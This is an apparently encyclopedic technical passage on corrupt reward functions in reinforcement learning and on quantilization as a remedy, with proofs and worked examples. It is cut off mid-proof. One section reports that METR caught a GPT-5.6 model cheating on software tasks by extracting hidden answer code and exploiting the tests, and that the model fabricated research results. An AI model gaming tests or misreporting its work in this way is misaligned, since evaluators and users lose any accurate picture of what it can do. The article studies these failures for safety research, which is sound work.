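# Quantilization and corrupt high-reward states in reinforcement learning

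## Rewards that are wrong in some states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it a high reward. The reward is a number that may be entered by a human supervisor or computed by another program from a sensor reading or a game score. Either way it can be wrong, for example because the program computing it has a bug, the sensor fails, or the score measures something slightly different from what the designers wanted. An agent that learns well will then tend to end up in situations where the reward is too high. In quantilization, one proposed remedy, the agent picks at random from a range of good options instead of taking the one that scores best.

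### States, policies and returns

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The reward function assigns a number to each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

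A cleaning robot works in a flat with three rooms, where the hall opens onto both the kitchen and the bathroom. The rooms are the states, and the actions are to stay or to go through a door. Each time step earns a reward of 0.1 in the hall, 0 in the bathroom, and 0.8 in the kitchen, where most of the dirt is. A policy is a rule, possibly random, that gives the next action from what the agent has seen so far. An example is "go to the kitchen and stay there". A trajectory is one complete sequence of states and actions, such as hall, go to kitchen, kitchen, stay, kitchen. The return is the total reward along a trajectory. Over five time steps that begin in the hall, the kitchen policy has a return of 0.1 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.3.

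When a task has no end, the total reward grows without limit, so researchers either average the reward per time step or discount the future, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k for some γ below 1. Both methods lead to the state-visit distribution, which is the share of time a policy spends in each state. The average reward is the sum, over all states, of this share times the state's reward. In the long run, the kitchen policy spends all its time in the kitchen and averages 0.8, while a robot that alternates between kitchen and hall spends half its time in each and averages 0.45. With discounting at γ = 0.9, the first step carries a tenth of the total weight, so the kitchen policy's distribution is 0.1 on the hall and 0.9 on the kitchen. The distribution leaves out the order of events, so a robot that repeatedly spends ten steps in the kitchen and then ten in the hall has the same long-run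 distribution as one that alternates every step.

### A boat race and a software test

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an early and much-cited case of a wrong reward. They had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which the aim, for most people, is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets beside the route, not for progress along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timed so that it hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

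The score in that game counted points accurately and was wrong only as a measure of what the designers wanted. DeepMind (2020) treated the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward that makes a goal easier to learn by rewarding steps toward it. A shaping reward can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based". Discounting aside, this means that it equals the change in some measure of progress, so a loop back to the same state earns no net reward. The boat's targets gave points again on every lap, so their reward was not potential-based.

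In a more recent case, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates the capabilities of AI systems, tried in June to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. The 50% time horizon is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*). METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

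The measured horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts. Its standard method counts them as failures and gives about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raises the estimate above 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. METR considers none of these figures robust. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, and METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions. According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges in its own document on the model that GPT-5.6 sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

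Here the automatic score corresponds to the reward signal, and the testers wanted to count only tasks solved as intended. Marking cheats as failures amounts to correcting the signal by hand, which works only where someone has noticed the cheating. METR's figures show how much a score can differ from what it is meant to measure, but because METR tested a finished model, they don't show which rewards in training led to the behaviour.

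### The corrupt reward MDP

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave such cases a common mathematical form. The cases include the boat race, a house robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, an agent that hijacks its own reward channel (wireheading), and an agent that infers its goal from a person's behaviour but systematically misreads it. In all of these the error persists. Most reinforcement learning methods can cope with a noisy reward because noise averages out over many visits, but the robot will get the same false reading every time it returns to the shower.

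A corrupt reward MDP is an MDP with finitely many states and rewards between 0 and 1, in which a corruption function stands between the agent and the true reward. Write R(s) for the true reward in state s, which is what the designers want counted. The corruption function C turns it into the observed reward, the number that the agent receives:

R̂(s) = C_s(R(s)).

C_s leaves the reward unchanged in states where the signal is right. In the shower, C_s maps every true reward to 1. A state is corrupt if its observed reward differs from its true reward, whether higher or lower. One could equally well omit C and define the true and observed reward functions separately.

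The agent's policy may depend on the states it has visited, the actions it has taken and the rewards it has observed, but never on R. Nor does the agent know T, R or C at the outset. It knows only that its environment belongs to some class of possible environments. The measure of performance is regret, the true reward that a policy loses compared with the best policy for the actual environment. If G(μ, π) is the expected true reward per time step of policy π in environment μ, then

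regret(μ, π) = max over π′ of G(μ, π′) − G(μ, π).

Regret is a demanding standard because the policy π′ that π is compared with may use full knowledge of μ. Worst-case regret is the largest regret of π in any environment in the class. A bound on it therefore holds even if the reward errors are in exactly the states the agent tends to visit, as they were in the lagoon.

Suppose the flat's bathroom has such a shower. A robot that maximises observed reward will stay there, observing a reward of 1 at every step but earning a true reward of 0. The best policy stays in the kitchen and earns a true reward of 0.8 per step, so the robot's long-run regret is 0.8 per step.

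### The No Free Lunch theorem

Everitt and colleagues prove that a cleverer policy could not avoid this without any knowledge of where the errors are. Their no-free-lunch theorem, named after earlier results on optimisation by Wolpert and Macready, assumes that true rewards lie on an evenly spaced scale from 0 to 1 and that every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. The worst-case regret of any policy is then at least half of the highest worst-case regret that a policy can have.

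The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. In the mirror image every true reward r becomes 1 − r, and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. Because the class contains every reward function and every corruption function, it contains the mirror image too. For the flat the pair looks like this:

| Room | Observed reward in both | True reward | True reward in the mirror image |
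|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Bathroom | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the mirror-image flat, the bathroom reading is correct and the other two are wrong. The robot cannot tell the two flats apart because it sees the same rooms and the same numbers in both, so any policy behaves identically in both. The robot's true rewards in the two flats add up to 1 at every step.

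Let g be a policy's average true reward in some environment, and let H and L be the highest and lowest averages that any policy could reach there. The policy's regret is H − g. In the mirror image, the policy earns 1 − g, and the best policy is the one that was worst before, which now earns 1 − L. The first policy's regret there is (1 − L) − (1 − g), which is g − L. The two regrets add up to H − L for any policy, so the larger of them is at least half of H − L. The theorem follows from choosing the environment in which H − L is greatest, because that gap is the largest regret that any policy can have in the class.

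In the flat, H is 0.8 and L is 0. A robot that always goes to the bathroom has a regret of 0.8 in the original and 0 in the mirror image, while one that always goes to the kitchen has a regret of 0 in the original and 0.8 in the mirror image. A robot that tosses a fair coin at the start to choose one of the two rooms, then stays there, has an expected regret of 0.4 in both versions. No policy has a lower worst-case expected regret across the pair.

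Everitt and colleagues do not find the result surprising, since observed reward need not have any connection to true reward when every corruption function is allowed. In their conclusions, they take the result to mean that no agent can outperform a random one. That is somewhat stronger than what they prove. The proof allows one policy to have half the worst-case regret of another, though half is still a large loss when the worst policy loses nearly everything.

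### What one has to assume

Any better guarantee requires limiting how the observed reward can differ from the true reward. All of Everitt and colleagues' positive results assume a limit on the number of corrupt states. The designers may have secured some states completely, such as those where the agent is back in the laboratory, and at most m of the remaining states are corrupt. If m = 0, no state is corrupt, and if no states are secured and m equals the total number of states, the assumption rules nothing out.

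Whether a small m is realistic depends largely on how one divides the world into states. The lagoon is a single exploit, but if a state records the boat's position, its heading and which targets are standing, the boat's circle passes through many states, all of them corrupt. Because m limits the number of corrupt states, designers who don't yet know of any exploit have little basis for choosing it. The model also assumes that there are finitely many states, that the agent always observes its state correctly, and that the corruption function never changes. Everitt and colleagues list the alternatives as open questions, including the case where the agent's actions change the corruption function.

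Three further conditions make the environment "easy". One is that the agent can get from any state to any other in finite expected time. This rules out traps, such as stairs that a robot could fall down and not recover from. Without traps, exploration does no lasting damage, and the reward lost to it becomes negligible in a long-run average.

The agent must also be able to stay in whatever state it likes. The cleaning robot can do this, but the boat can't because it scores by moving from target to target. Everitt and colleagues concede that agents typically lack this control outside toy problems and bandits (tasks where the agent repeatedly faces the same choice). They assume it anyway for convenience, and because a failure is more significant when the environment is easy.

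The last condition requires high rewards to be common. For every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the states outside the secured set may have a true reward below δ. Everitt and colleagues point out that at least half of these states must then have a true reward of 1/2 or more. Similarly, at least a third must have 2/3 or more. If there are ten such states, ranked from worst to best, their rewards must be at least 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, up to 1. The flat falls far short of this condition. The condition is meant to exclude needle-in-a-haystack environments, where the only state worth reaching is corrupt and has an observed reward of 0, so no agent could recognise it.

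Everitt and colleagues admit that rewards are often sparse in practice, but there are usually many ways to get some reward, and they expect a weaker version of the condition to hold in many practical situations. That seems fair for a task like cleaning, where many states are acceptable, and less so for a race that gives reward only at the finish. Read literally, the condition also forbids a true reward of exactly 0, which they assign to the boat's circle. With n states, though, it only requires a true reward of at least 1/n, so the conflict hardly matters when n is large.

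Everitt and colleagues let the error in a corrupt state be as large as the reward scale allows and limit only how many such states there are. A more obvious assumption would be that observed and true reward never differ by more than some small ε, but this fails in every one of the motivating examples. The shower has an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and the circling boat outscores human players while making no progress in the race. The assumption would also remove most of the problem. A policy that maximises observed reward would have a true average at most ε below its observed one, and the best policy's observed average would be at most ε below its true one, so the maximiser could lose no more than 2ε per step. Limiting the number of corrupt states does not help an agent that maximises observed reward, because a single corrupt state may have the highest observed reward of all,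 but it gives an agent that chooses at random among many states with high observed reward a fair chance of missing that state.

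## Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution of actions

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in 2015 and described it in 2016 in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which is a probability distribution over actions that its designers trust, and picks an action at random from the highest-scoring part. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them. The agent then behaves like a compromise between a person and a maximiser.

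Taylor illustrates what can go wrong with a maximiser using a program meant to make money on the stock market. If the program's goal counts only money, the most profitable plan may crash the market. Human traders very rarely choose such a plan, so it has a low probability in a base distribution built from their choices, and a quantilizer is unlikely to draw it.

Quantilization is a precise version of satisficing, which means settling for any action that is good enough. A common objection to satisficing is that an agent could reach its threshold by building a maximiser to do the work. MIRI points out that this is much less of a problem for a quantilizer. Hardly anyone who sets out to trade shares would start by building a maximiser, so that action has a low probability in the base distribution, which limits how often a quantilizer will choose it.

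### The definition

An action here can be as small as one move or as large as a plan for a whole year. Write B(a) for the base probability of action a, and R̂(a) for its observed value, the reward that the agent expects from it according to its own signal. The designers choose a fraction q, above 0 and at most 1. Rank the actions by observed value, best first, with ties in any order. Then go down the list, adding up the base probabilities, until the total reaches q. The action at which this happens is the borderline action. If A is the total base probability of the actions ranked above it, the quantilizer takes action a with probability

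Q(a) = B(a)/q if a ranks above the borderline action,

Q(a) = 1 − A/q if a is the borderline action,

Q(a) = 0 if a ranks below it.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the definition in this form. The middle line assigns the remaining probability to the borderline action, so that the total is 1. For example, suppose q is 0.2 and three actions, ordered from best to worst, have base probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The first action gets 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The second brings the running total of base probabilities to 0.4, which is above 0.2, so it is the borderline action and gets the remaining 0.5, and the third gets 0.

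The "top fraction q" is a share of probability, not of the number of actions. If people choose a reckless plan once in a million decisions, all reckless plans together have a millionth of the probability in the base distribution, however many there are.

At q = 1 the quantilizer reproduces the base distribution, which is pure imitation. As q falls, it concentrates on higher-scoring actions. Once q is no larger than the base probability of the top-ranked action, it always takes that action. Quantilizers only take actions in the support of the base distribution, meaning those with a base probability above 0, so the quantilizer is then a maximiser only within that support.

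### The bound on hidden cost

Let R(a) be the true value of action a. The action's hidden cost, h(a) = R̂(a) − R(a), is the amount by which the signal overrates it. Taylor assumes this is never negative, and the results change if hidden errors can also be favourable. The designers do not know h for any particular action, but they may have reason to think it is low on average under the base distribution, for instance because ordinary trading seldom crashes a market.

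The proof rests on the probability ratio, Q(a)/B(a), which is how many times likelier an action is under the quantilizer than under the base distribution. This ratio is never above 1/q. It equals 1/q for actions above the borderline and 0 for those below. For the borderline action, A + B(a) is at least q, since that is where the running total reaches q. Dividing by q and rearranging gives 1 − A/q ≤ B(a)/q, so the limit holds there too. Now multiply Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q by h(a) and add up over all actions:

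Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ B(a) h(a).

Multiplying by h(a) preserves the inequality because h(a) is never negative. If K is the average hidden cost under the base distribution, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most K/q. Its expected true value is therefore at least its expected observed value minus K/q.

A 0.1-quantilizer, which draws from the top 10%, therefore has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer has at most 100 times. The same limit applies to the probability of any particular disaster. If one in a million of the traders' plans would crash the market, a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking such a plan on each draw. The proof doesn't depend on what the hidden costs are or which actions carry them, so the bound holds even for harms the designers never thought of. However, it only covers a single draw,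 and the ratios can multiply over repeated decisions.

### Why no other rule guarantees more

Suppose the designers know only that the average hidden cost under the base distribution is K, and want the best guarantee this allows. For any agent, let P(a) be the probability that it takes action a, and let t be the highest ratio of P(a) to the probability of a under the base distribution. An adversary who knows P then chooses how the hidden cost is distributed across actions.

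The adversary does best by putting all the hidden cost on an action a* where the ratio is t. Setting h(a*) = K/B(a*) and every other hidden cost to 0 gives the base distribution an average hidden cost of B(a*) × K/B(a*) = K, as required. The agent's expected hidden cost is then P(a*) × K/B(a*) = tK. By the previous proof it cannot be higher, so the worst case depends on the agent only through t. An agent that gives any probability to an action outside the base distribution's support has no guarantee, because the adversary can put an unlimited cost there without changing the base average.

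This adversary must be able to make one rare action very costly. When all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no action can have a cost above 1, so the adversary may have to spread the cost over several actions, and the worst-case cost can be lower than tK. The upper bound of K/q for a quantilizer holds either way.

When the ratio is capped at 1/q, the agent that earns the most observed reward is a quantilizer. Under this cap, no action can have a probability above B(a)/q. If an agent gives an action less than its maximum while giving some probability to a worse-scoring one, shifting a little probability from the worse action to the better one raises the observed reward and respects the cap. An optimal agent therefore gives the best-scoring actions their maximum probability, at most one action a smaller share, and the rest none, which is the definition of a quantilizer. As Carey states the result,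 for any strategy within the support, there is some hidden cost under which it does no better than the guarantee of a quantilizer with the same highest ratio.

The theorem also explains why a quantilizer has to be random. An agent that always takes the same action a has a ratio of 1/B(a), which is very high if people seldom take that exact action. When actions vary continuously, as with the angle of a steering wheel, each exact value has a base probability of 0, so the possible loss has no limit. Carey notes that this also undermines methods that always take the action with the highest weighted sum of reward and resemblance to human demonstrations. Such methods have no guarantee of this kind, even though they may look like a compromise between imitation and optimisation.

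In *Another view of quantilizers*, a post from January 2016, Taylor reached the same result from Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The observed value is an estimate that may be too high or too low, with an average error of at most K under the base distribution. Taylor looks for the choice with the best worst-case true value. An adversary gains nothing by making an action better than it looks, so in the worst case every error is an overestimate, and the best way to act is a quantilizer for some q. The agent can also do nothing, which has a value of 0, so it should act only if the quantilizer guarantees a value above 0.

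### One corrupt action in a hundred

Suppose that 1% of the base distribution consists of corrupt actions, like the robot's stay in the shower, with an observed value of 1 and a true value of 0. Another 19% are good actions worth 0.9, and the remaining 80% are ordinary actions worth 0.1. For both of these groups, the observed value equals the true value. The average hidden cost K is then 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.

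| q | Chance of a corrupt action | Chance of a good action | Chance of an ordinary action | Expected observed reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 19% | 80% | 0.261 | 0.251 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 38% | 60% | 0.422 | 0.402 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 95% | 0% | 0.905 | 0.855 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0.920 | 0.720 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 |

At q = 0.05, for example, the corrupt actions get 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 of the probability and the good ones get the remaining 0.8. The true reward is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. In every row the observed reward exceeds the true reward by exactly 0.01/q. The bound is tight here because the corrupt actions are at the top of the ranking.

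In this example, a quantilizer samples too many mediocre actions if q is too large. At q = 0.5, three draws in five are still ordinary, and the agent earns less than half of what it could. If q is too small, most or all of the remaining actions are corrupt. This failure is harder to notice than the first because the observed reward keeps rising as q decreases in the table. Lowering q from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the observed reward slightly but reduces the true reward by 0.135.

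If the reward signal is bad enough, no value of q helps. Suppose the 19% of good actions were corrupt as well. Only the ordinary actions would then have any true value, and sampling more from the top would make them rarer. The true reward would be 0.08 at q = 1, 0.06 at q = 0.5, and 0 at q = 0.2. Plain imitation (q = 1) would be the best quantilizer, and the designers would need a different reward.

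### Choosing q

Designers who can specify a value for K can choose the q with the best guarantee, where the guarantee is the expected observed reward minus K/q. To find this q, they can start with the best-scoring action and keep adding the next one down the ranking as long as its observed value is higher than the current guarantee. This works because the guarantee multiplied by q equals the summed observed value of the top fraction, weighted by base probability, minus the fixed amount K. Adding an action whose value is above the guarantee therefore raises the guarantee, just as adding an above-average item raises an average.

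In the example, the top 1% alone has a guarantee of 1 − 0.01/0.01 = 0. Adding all the good actions, which score 0.9, raises the guarantee to 0.855. Adding the next action, which scores 0.1, would lower it, so the process stops at q = 0.2.

The estimate of K need not be accurate in this case. The same rule gives q = 0.2 for any estimate between 0.001 and 0.161, because observed value drops so sharply from the good actions to the ordinary ones. If the designers estimate K to be above 0.161, they should choose imitation. If they estimate it to be below 0.001, the rule restricts sampling to the top 1%, and their agent earns nothing. Where observed value declines gradually, the best q is likely to be more sensitive to K.

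To estimate K, designers have to find the true value of a sample of base actions, and a sample can easily miss rare errors. In the example, a random sample of 50 actions has about a 60% chance of containing no corrupt action. Designers who concluded from such a sample that K was 0 would end up with a maximiser.

They could instead choose q by starting from the risk they will accept. If ten times the expected hidden cost of ordinary human behaviour is acceptable, then q can be as low as 0.1. This doesn't require knowing how observed value is distributed, but it doesn't ensure that the agent will be very useful. It also tempts them to keep lowering q, since each small reduction raises the observed reward and adds only a little risk.

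The agent can instead draw from all actions whose score is within a set distance of the best score. This excludes mediocre actions more reliably but is more vulnerable to corrupt ones. In the example, a distance of 0.2 gives the same draw as q = 0.2, while a distance of 0.05 leaves only corrupt actions. To choose the distance, the designers would have to know roughly how far a false score can exceed a true one.

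It may be easier to change the task so that many safe actions reach the highest possible score. An agent in a workshop with all the tools it needs might have the goal of making one paperclip, with no credit for a second. In the numerical example, capping the observed value at 0.9 has this effect because it ties the corrupt and good actions. If tied actions share the probability in proportion to their base probabilities, the chance of a corrupt action is 5% for every q up to 0.2, and the true reward stays at 0.855 however small q becomes. The designers need to be confident that many safe actions reach the cap, and they may well be for a task as simple as making one paperclip.

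If the worst errors are likely to be at the very top, a quantilizer could leave out those actions. In the example, dropping the top 1% and drawing from the next 19% would give a true reward of 0.9. But the designers may be wrong about where the errors are. With the same observed values and the same K, the hidden cost could lie among the good actions instead. The narrower draw has a probability ratio of 1/0.19, so its guarantee is 0.9 − 0.01/0.19, or about 0.847, compared with 0.855 for the full top fifth. Taylor's theorem supports the full top fifth because it assumes the designers know nothing about where the errors lie. Designers with good evidence that errors gather at the top would do better to give up 0.008 of the guarantee for a likely gain of 0.045.

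### Is a quantilizer just an optimiser with a short output?

One objection to quantilizers is that they amount to a powerful optimiser that can send only a short message to the outside world, an idea AI safety researchers had already considered and found inadequate. According to this objection, a quantilizer with q = 2^−n scores about as well as an optimiser whose output is limited to n bits, give or take a constant number of bits. For q = 0.01, n is between 6 and 7.

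Suppose a fixed random-number program draws a long list of actions from the base distribution. About one in 2^n of them belongs to the top fraction 2^−n, so the first such action will almost certainly appear within a small multiple of 2^n entries. Stating its position in the list takes a few more than n bits. An optimiser with that many bits can therefore select it, and so do at least as well as the worst action a quantilizer might draw. With a few more bits, it can select a higher-ranked action.

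Suppose the base distribution gives more weight to actions with shorter descriptions. An action that takes n bits to describe then has a base probability of at least 2^−n, up to a constant factor. A quantilizer with q set to this lower bound draws only actions that score at least as well as the best n-bit action.

Both halves of the argument compare observed value, but a quantilizer's guarantee concerns hidden cost. The second half also relies on a base distribution that nobody has reason to trust. Weighting plans by description length makes a destructive plan fairly likely if it can be described briefly. A quantilizer on that base would be about as dangerous as the optimiser with the short output. Its hidden cost would still be at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, but that bound could be enormous.

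If the base distribution instead consists of what careful traders do, an optimiser can use 7 bits to pick the best of 128 fresh samples of their plans. This method, called best-of-n sampling, chooses any given plan at most 128 times as often as the traders do. There is no such limit if the optimiser uses the same 7 bits to describe an arbitrary program.

The objection does show that we can't judge safety from q without knowing the base distribution. It also has some force when the base distribution is trustworthy but q is extremely small. A q of one in a billion corresponds to about 30 bits of selection, and it only bounds the hidden cost at a billion times the human level, which provides little assurance of safety.

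### What the base distribution must already avoid

A quantilizer can make the base distribution's rare mistakes 1/q times as common. If corrupt actions have a total base probability of p and rank at the top, the quantilizer takes one with probability p/q, and always takes one once p reaches q. So p has to be well below q. Even that may not be enough for irreversible harms, which have to be so rare under the base distribution that 1/q times their probability is still acceptable.

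MIRI gives the example of a system with the goal of curing cancer. An imperfectly written goal might give a high score to a plan that lowers cancer rates by increasing the rate of some other fatal disease. The quantilizer is unlikely to choose this plan as long as the base distribution gives it a very low probability. The same is true of seizing resources, which would help with almost any goal. In both cases, the base distribution has to make up for what the goal leaves out by giving low probability to harmful plans, including those that nobody has thought to rule out.

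Human behaviour is a natural choice of base distribution, but it is not always safe in the required sense. MIRI reports that quantilizers do poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. An everyday decision might set off long chains of consequences, with large harms and large benefits that roughly cancel out across the base distribution. The average then looks harmless, but a quantilizer can multiply the harms without also multiplying the benefits.

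The designers also need a source for the distribution, most likely a model trained to predict what a person would do. A very good model might predict one action with near certainty, and the quantilizer would then take that action at nearly any q. If a less accurate model offers more variety, some of it comes from the model's mistakes. Suppose one in a thousand of its samples is an action that no person would take. If some of those actions score very well, a quantilizer with a small q will pick them. A person could provide real variety by deliberately acting at random, but it isn't obvious how to do that well.

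Drawing the action is straightforward when the distribution is given and q is moderate. For q = 0.1, the designers can take 1,000 samples, rank them by observed value, and choose one of the best 100 at random. But when q is one in a million, finding a single acceptable action takes about a million samples, so the agent would have to search for good actions directly. Training it to stay within the cap is hard when nobody can measure the hidden cost.

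One suggestion is to train a second program alongside the agent to place bets. The program receives an action that is equally likely to have come from the agent or from the base distribution, and it may bet that the action came from the agent. It wins 1 if it is right and loses 1/q if it is wrong. Its expected gain from betting on action a is proportional to P(a) − B(a)/q, which is positive only if the agent takes that action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. An agent trained to leave no profitable bets would therefore stay within the cap, at least as far as the second program can distinguish the agent's actions from those of the base distribution.

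The entry *Quantilization* on the online forum LessWrong describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, an author of a related proposal for risk-averse AI systems says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

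## Sampling among states with high observed reward

Everitt and colleagues apply quantilization to states instead of actions. Their agent finds the states with high observed reward, picks one at random and stays there. They propose this to remedy a failure that occurs even in easy environments, where the agent can reach any state and stay in it, high true rewards are common, and only a few states are corrupt.

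### Two agents that fail in easy environments

The failure affects both an agent that maximises observed reward and a Bayesian agent that treats observed reward only as evidence. The Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each environment it might be in, updates these probabilities as it explores, and maximises expected true reward. It gains nothing from a false reading, but its worst-case regret can be just as high. For any number n ≥ 2 of unsecured states, Everitt and colleagues construct a class of easy environments with at most two corrupt states in which both agents have a worst-case long-run regret of 1 − 1/n per step. No agent could do worse there, because every state has a true reward of at least 1/n.

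The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose a robot can move between any two of ten rooms in one step. The observed reward is 0.1 in room 1, 0.2 in room 2, and so on up to 1 in room 10. If the robot maximises observed reward, it settles in room 10. But the true reward may be 1 in room 1 and 0.1 in room 10. The robot then earns 0.1 per step, while the best policy stays in room 1 and earns 1, so the regret is 0.9.

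The Bayesian agent may instead start with a prior under which very high readings are likely to be corrupt, and so settle in room 9. In that case, suppose room 9 has a true reward of 0.1, room 1 has a true reward of 1, and the other readings are correct. If the prior makes corruption seem so likely that the agent prefers room 1, suppose all the readings are correct, so that room 1 is worth 0.1. The regret is 0.9 in each case. All these cases meet the conditions for an easy environment, and the robot cannot tell them apart because it sees the same ten readings in each. With 1,000 rooms, the regret would be 0.999.

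The swap requires two corrupt states because the best room has a true reward of 1, so a single false reading elsewhere could only tie with it. The argument also assumes that, after seeing the readings, the Bayesian agent strictly prefers one room to all others. This holds for almost all priors, although it may fail for some very uniform ones.

This result concerns the worst case. Averaged over environments according to its own starting probabilities, the Bayesian agent earns at least as much true reward as any other agent, including a quantilizer, so designers who trusted those probabilities would have no reason to add randomness. A quantilizer is useful because designers rarely know how likely each kind of reward error is, and a wrong guess can leave the Bayesian agent with almost no true reward.

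More data would also help. In the ten rooms, the robot can learn a room's reward only by being in that room, so it has no other reading to check a false one against. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true reward of every state if each state's reward is reported in at least one secured state or in more than 2m states, where m is the largest number of states that may be corrupt. In the second case, at most m of the reports can be wrong, so the majority is right. For example, a person in the kitchen could tell the robot that standing in the shower is worthless. When either condition holds, the Bayesian agent's long-run regret falls to zero. Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilization for cases where the designers can't supply this information.

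### Drawing a state and staying there

The designers choose a threshold δ below 1. The agent moves at random until it has visited every state at least once. It then picks a state uniformly at random from Sδ, the set of states with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. The number of states in Sδ is written |Sδ|.

With a threshold of δ = 0.5, the robot in the flat from the first section again chooses between the kitchen and the corrupt bathroom with equal probability, and its expected regret is 0.4. With δ = 0.9, only the bathroom passes the threshold, so the robot goes there every time. Random sampling therefore protects the robot only if enough uncorrupted states pass the threshold.

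To get a general bound, suppose that all m corrupt states pass the threshold and have a true reward of 0. Each of the other |Sδ| − m states has a true reward equal to its observed reward, which is at least δ. The agent draws one of these sound states with probability 1 − m/|Sδ|, so its expected true reward per step is at least δ(1 − m/|Sδ|). The best policy earns at most 1 per step. The long-run regret is therefore at most

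1 − δ(1 − m/|Sδ|).

The initial exploration doesn't affect this long-run average. If m is as large as |Sδ|, the bound says nothing.

The next step is to choose δ. Raising it makes each sound state on the list more valuable but shortens the list, which makes a corrupt draw more likely. In an easy environment, at most a fraction δ of the states have a reward below δ, so Everitt and colleagues take |Sδ| to be at least (1 − δ)|S|, where |S| is the total number of states. (They take no credit for secured states here. If there are any, |S| should count only the others, since the condition on high rewards covers only those.) Writing p for m/|S|, the largest possible share of corrupt states, the guaranteed true reward becomes

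δ(1 − p/(1 − δ)).

Its derivative with respect to δ is 1 − p/(1 − δ)². Setting this to zero gives 1 − δ = √p, so the best threshold is δ = 1 − √(m/|S|). Both factors in the guarantee then equal 1 − √p, and the regret is at most

1 − (1 − √(m/|S|))².

For an environment with 1,000 states, this gives:

| Corrupt states | Best δ | States on the list, at least | Chance of a corrupt draw, at most | Bound on regret |
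|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.1%) | 0.968 | 32 | 3% | 0.06 |
| 10 (1%) | 0.900 | 100 | 10% | 0.19 |
| 100 (10%) | 0.684 | 316 | 32% | 0.53 |

In an environment of this size with only two corrupt states, the two maximising agents can have a regret of 0.999, while the quantilizer's regret is bounded at about 0.09. But this bound improves slowly as corruption gets rarer. For small p it is roughly 2√p, so the number of corrupt states has to fall to about a quarter to halve the bound.

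The figures are somewhat pessimistic, because the proof uses a true reward of only δ for every sound state on the list. In an easy environment the true rewards must be spread at least evenly up to 1, so when the list is as short as the condition allows, the true rewards of its sound states average about halfway between δ and 1. With 1% of states corrupt and δ = 0.9, the regret is then at most about 0.14 instead of 0.19. An analysis of this kind lowers the constant in front of the square root but does not remove the square root.

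The best δ also depends on m, which the designers have to guess. Suppose they set δ for 0.1% corrupt states and the real share is 1%. The bound is then 0.34, compared with 0.19 for the right threshold. If the real share is 10%, there may be more corrupt states than the 32 states they counted on sampling from, and the bound gives no protection. Overestimating m also weakens the bound. A threshold set for 10% gives a bound of 0.32 when the real share is 0.1%, because the agent accepts many mediocre states to avoid a very small risk. Even with no corrupt states, a quantilizer can lose up to 1 − δ per step, while an agent that maximises observed reward loses nothing. In the conference version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues call this a "sometimes reasonable price" for robustness, but warn that the loss may be much greater when corrupt states are numerous or high rewards scarce.

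The same bound holds when rewards are noisy. The agent then has to visit each state many times, until it knows the average observed reward there to within a small margin.

### A gap in the proof

The proof replaces |Sδ| with (1 − δ)|S|, which isn't quite right. The easy-environment condition concerns true rewards, but the agent makes its list from observed ones, and corruption can also make a good state look bad. Suppose exactly ten of 100 states have a true reward of 0.9 or more. If one of those ten is corrupt and has an observed reward of 0, only nine states may pass a threshold of 0.9, although the proof requires ten.

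The bound still holds, because a corrupt state missing from the list cannot also be a bad state on it. Let *N* be the number of states with a true reward of at least δ. By the condition, *N* is at least (1 − δ)|*S*|. Let *b* be the number of these states missing from the list because their readings are too low, and let *a* be the number of bad states on the list because their readings are too high. The missing states and the bad states are all corrupt, so *a* + *b* is at most *m*. The list then has *N* − *b* good states and *a* bad ones.

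If N is no larger than m, the original bound promises nothing, so there is nothing to check. Otherwise the worst case has a + b = m, and the ratio of good to bad states is

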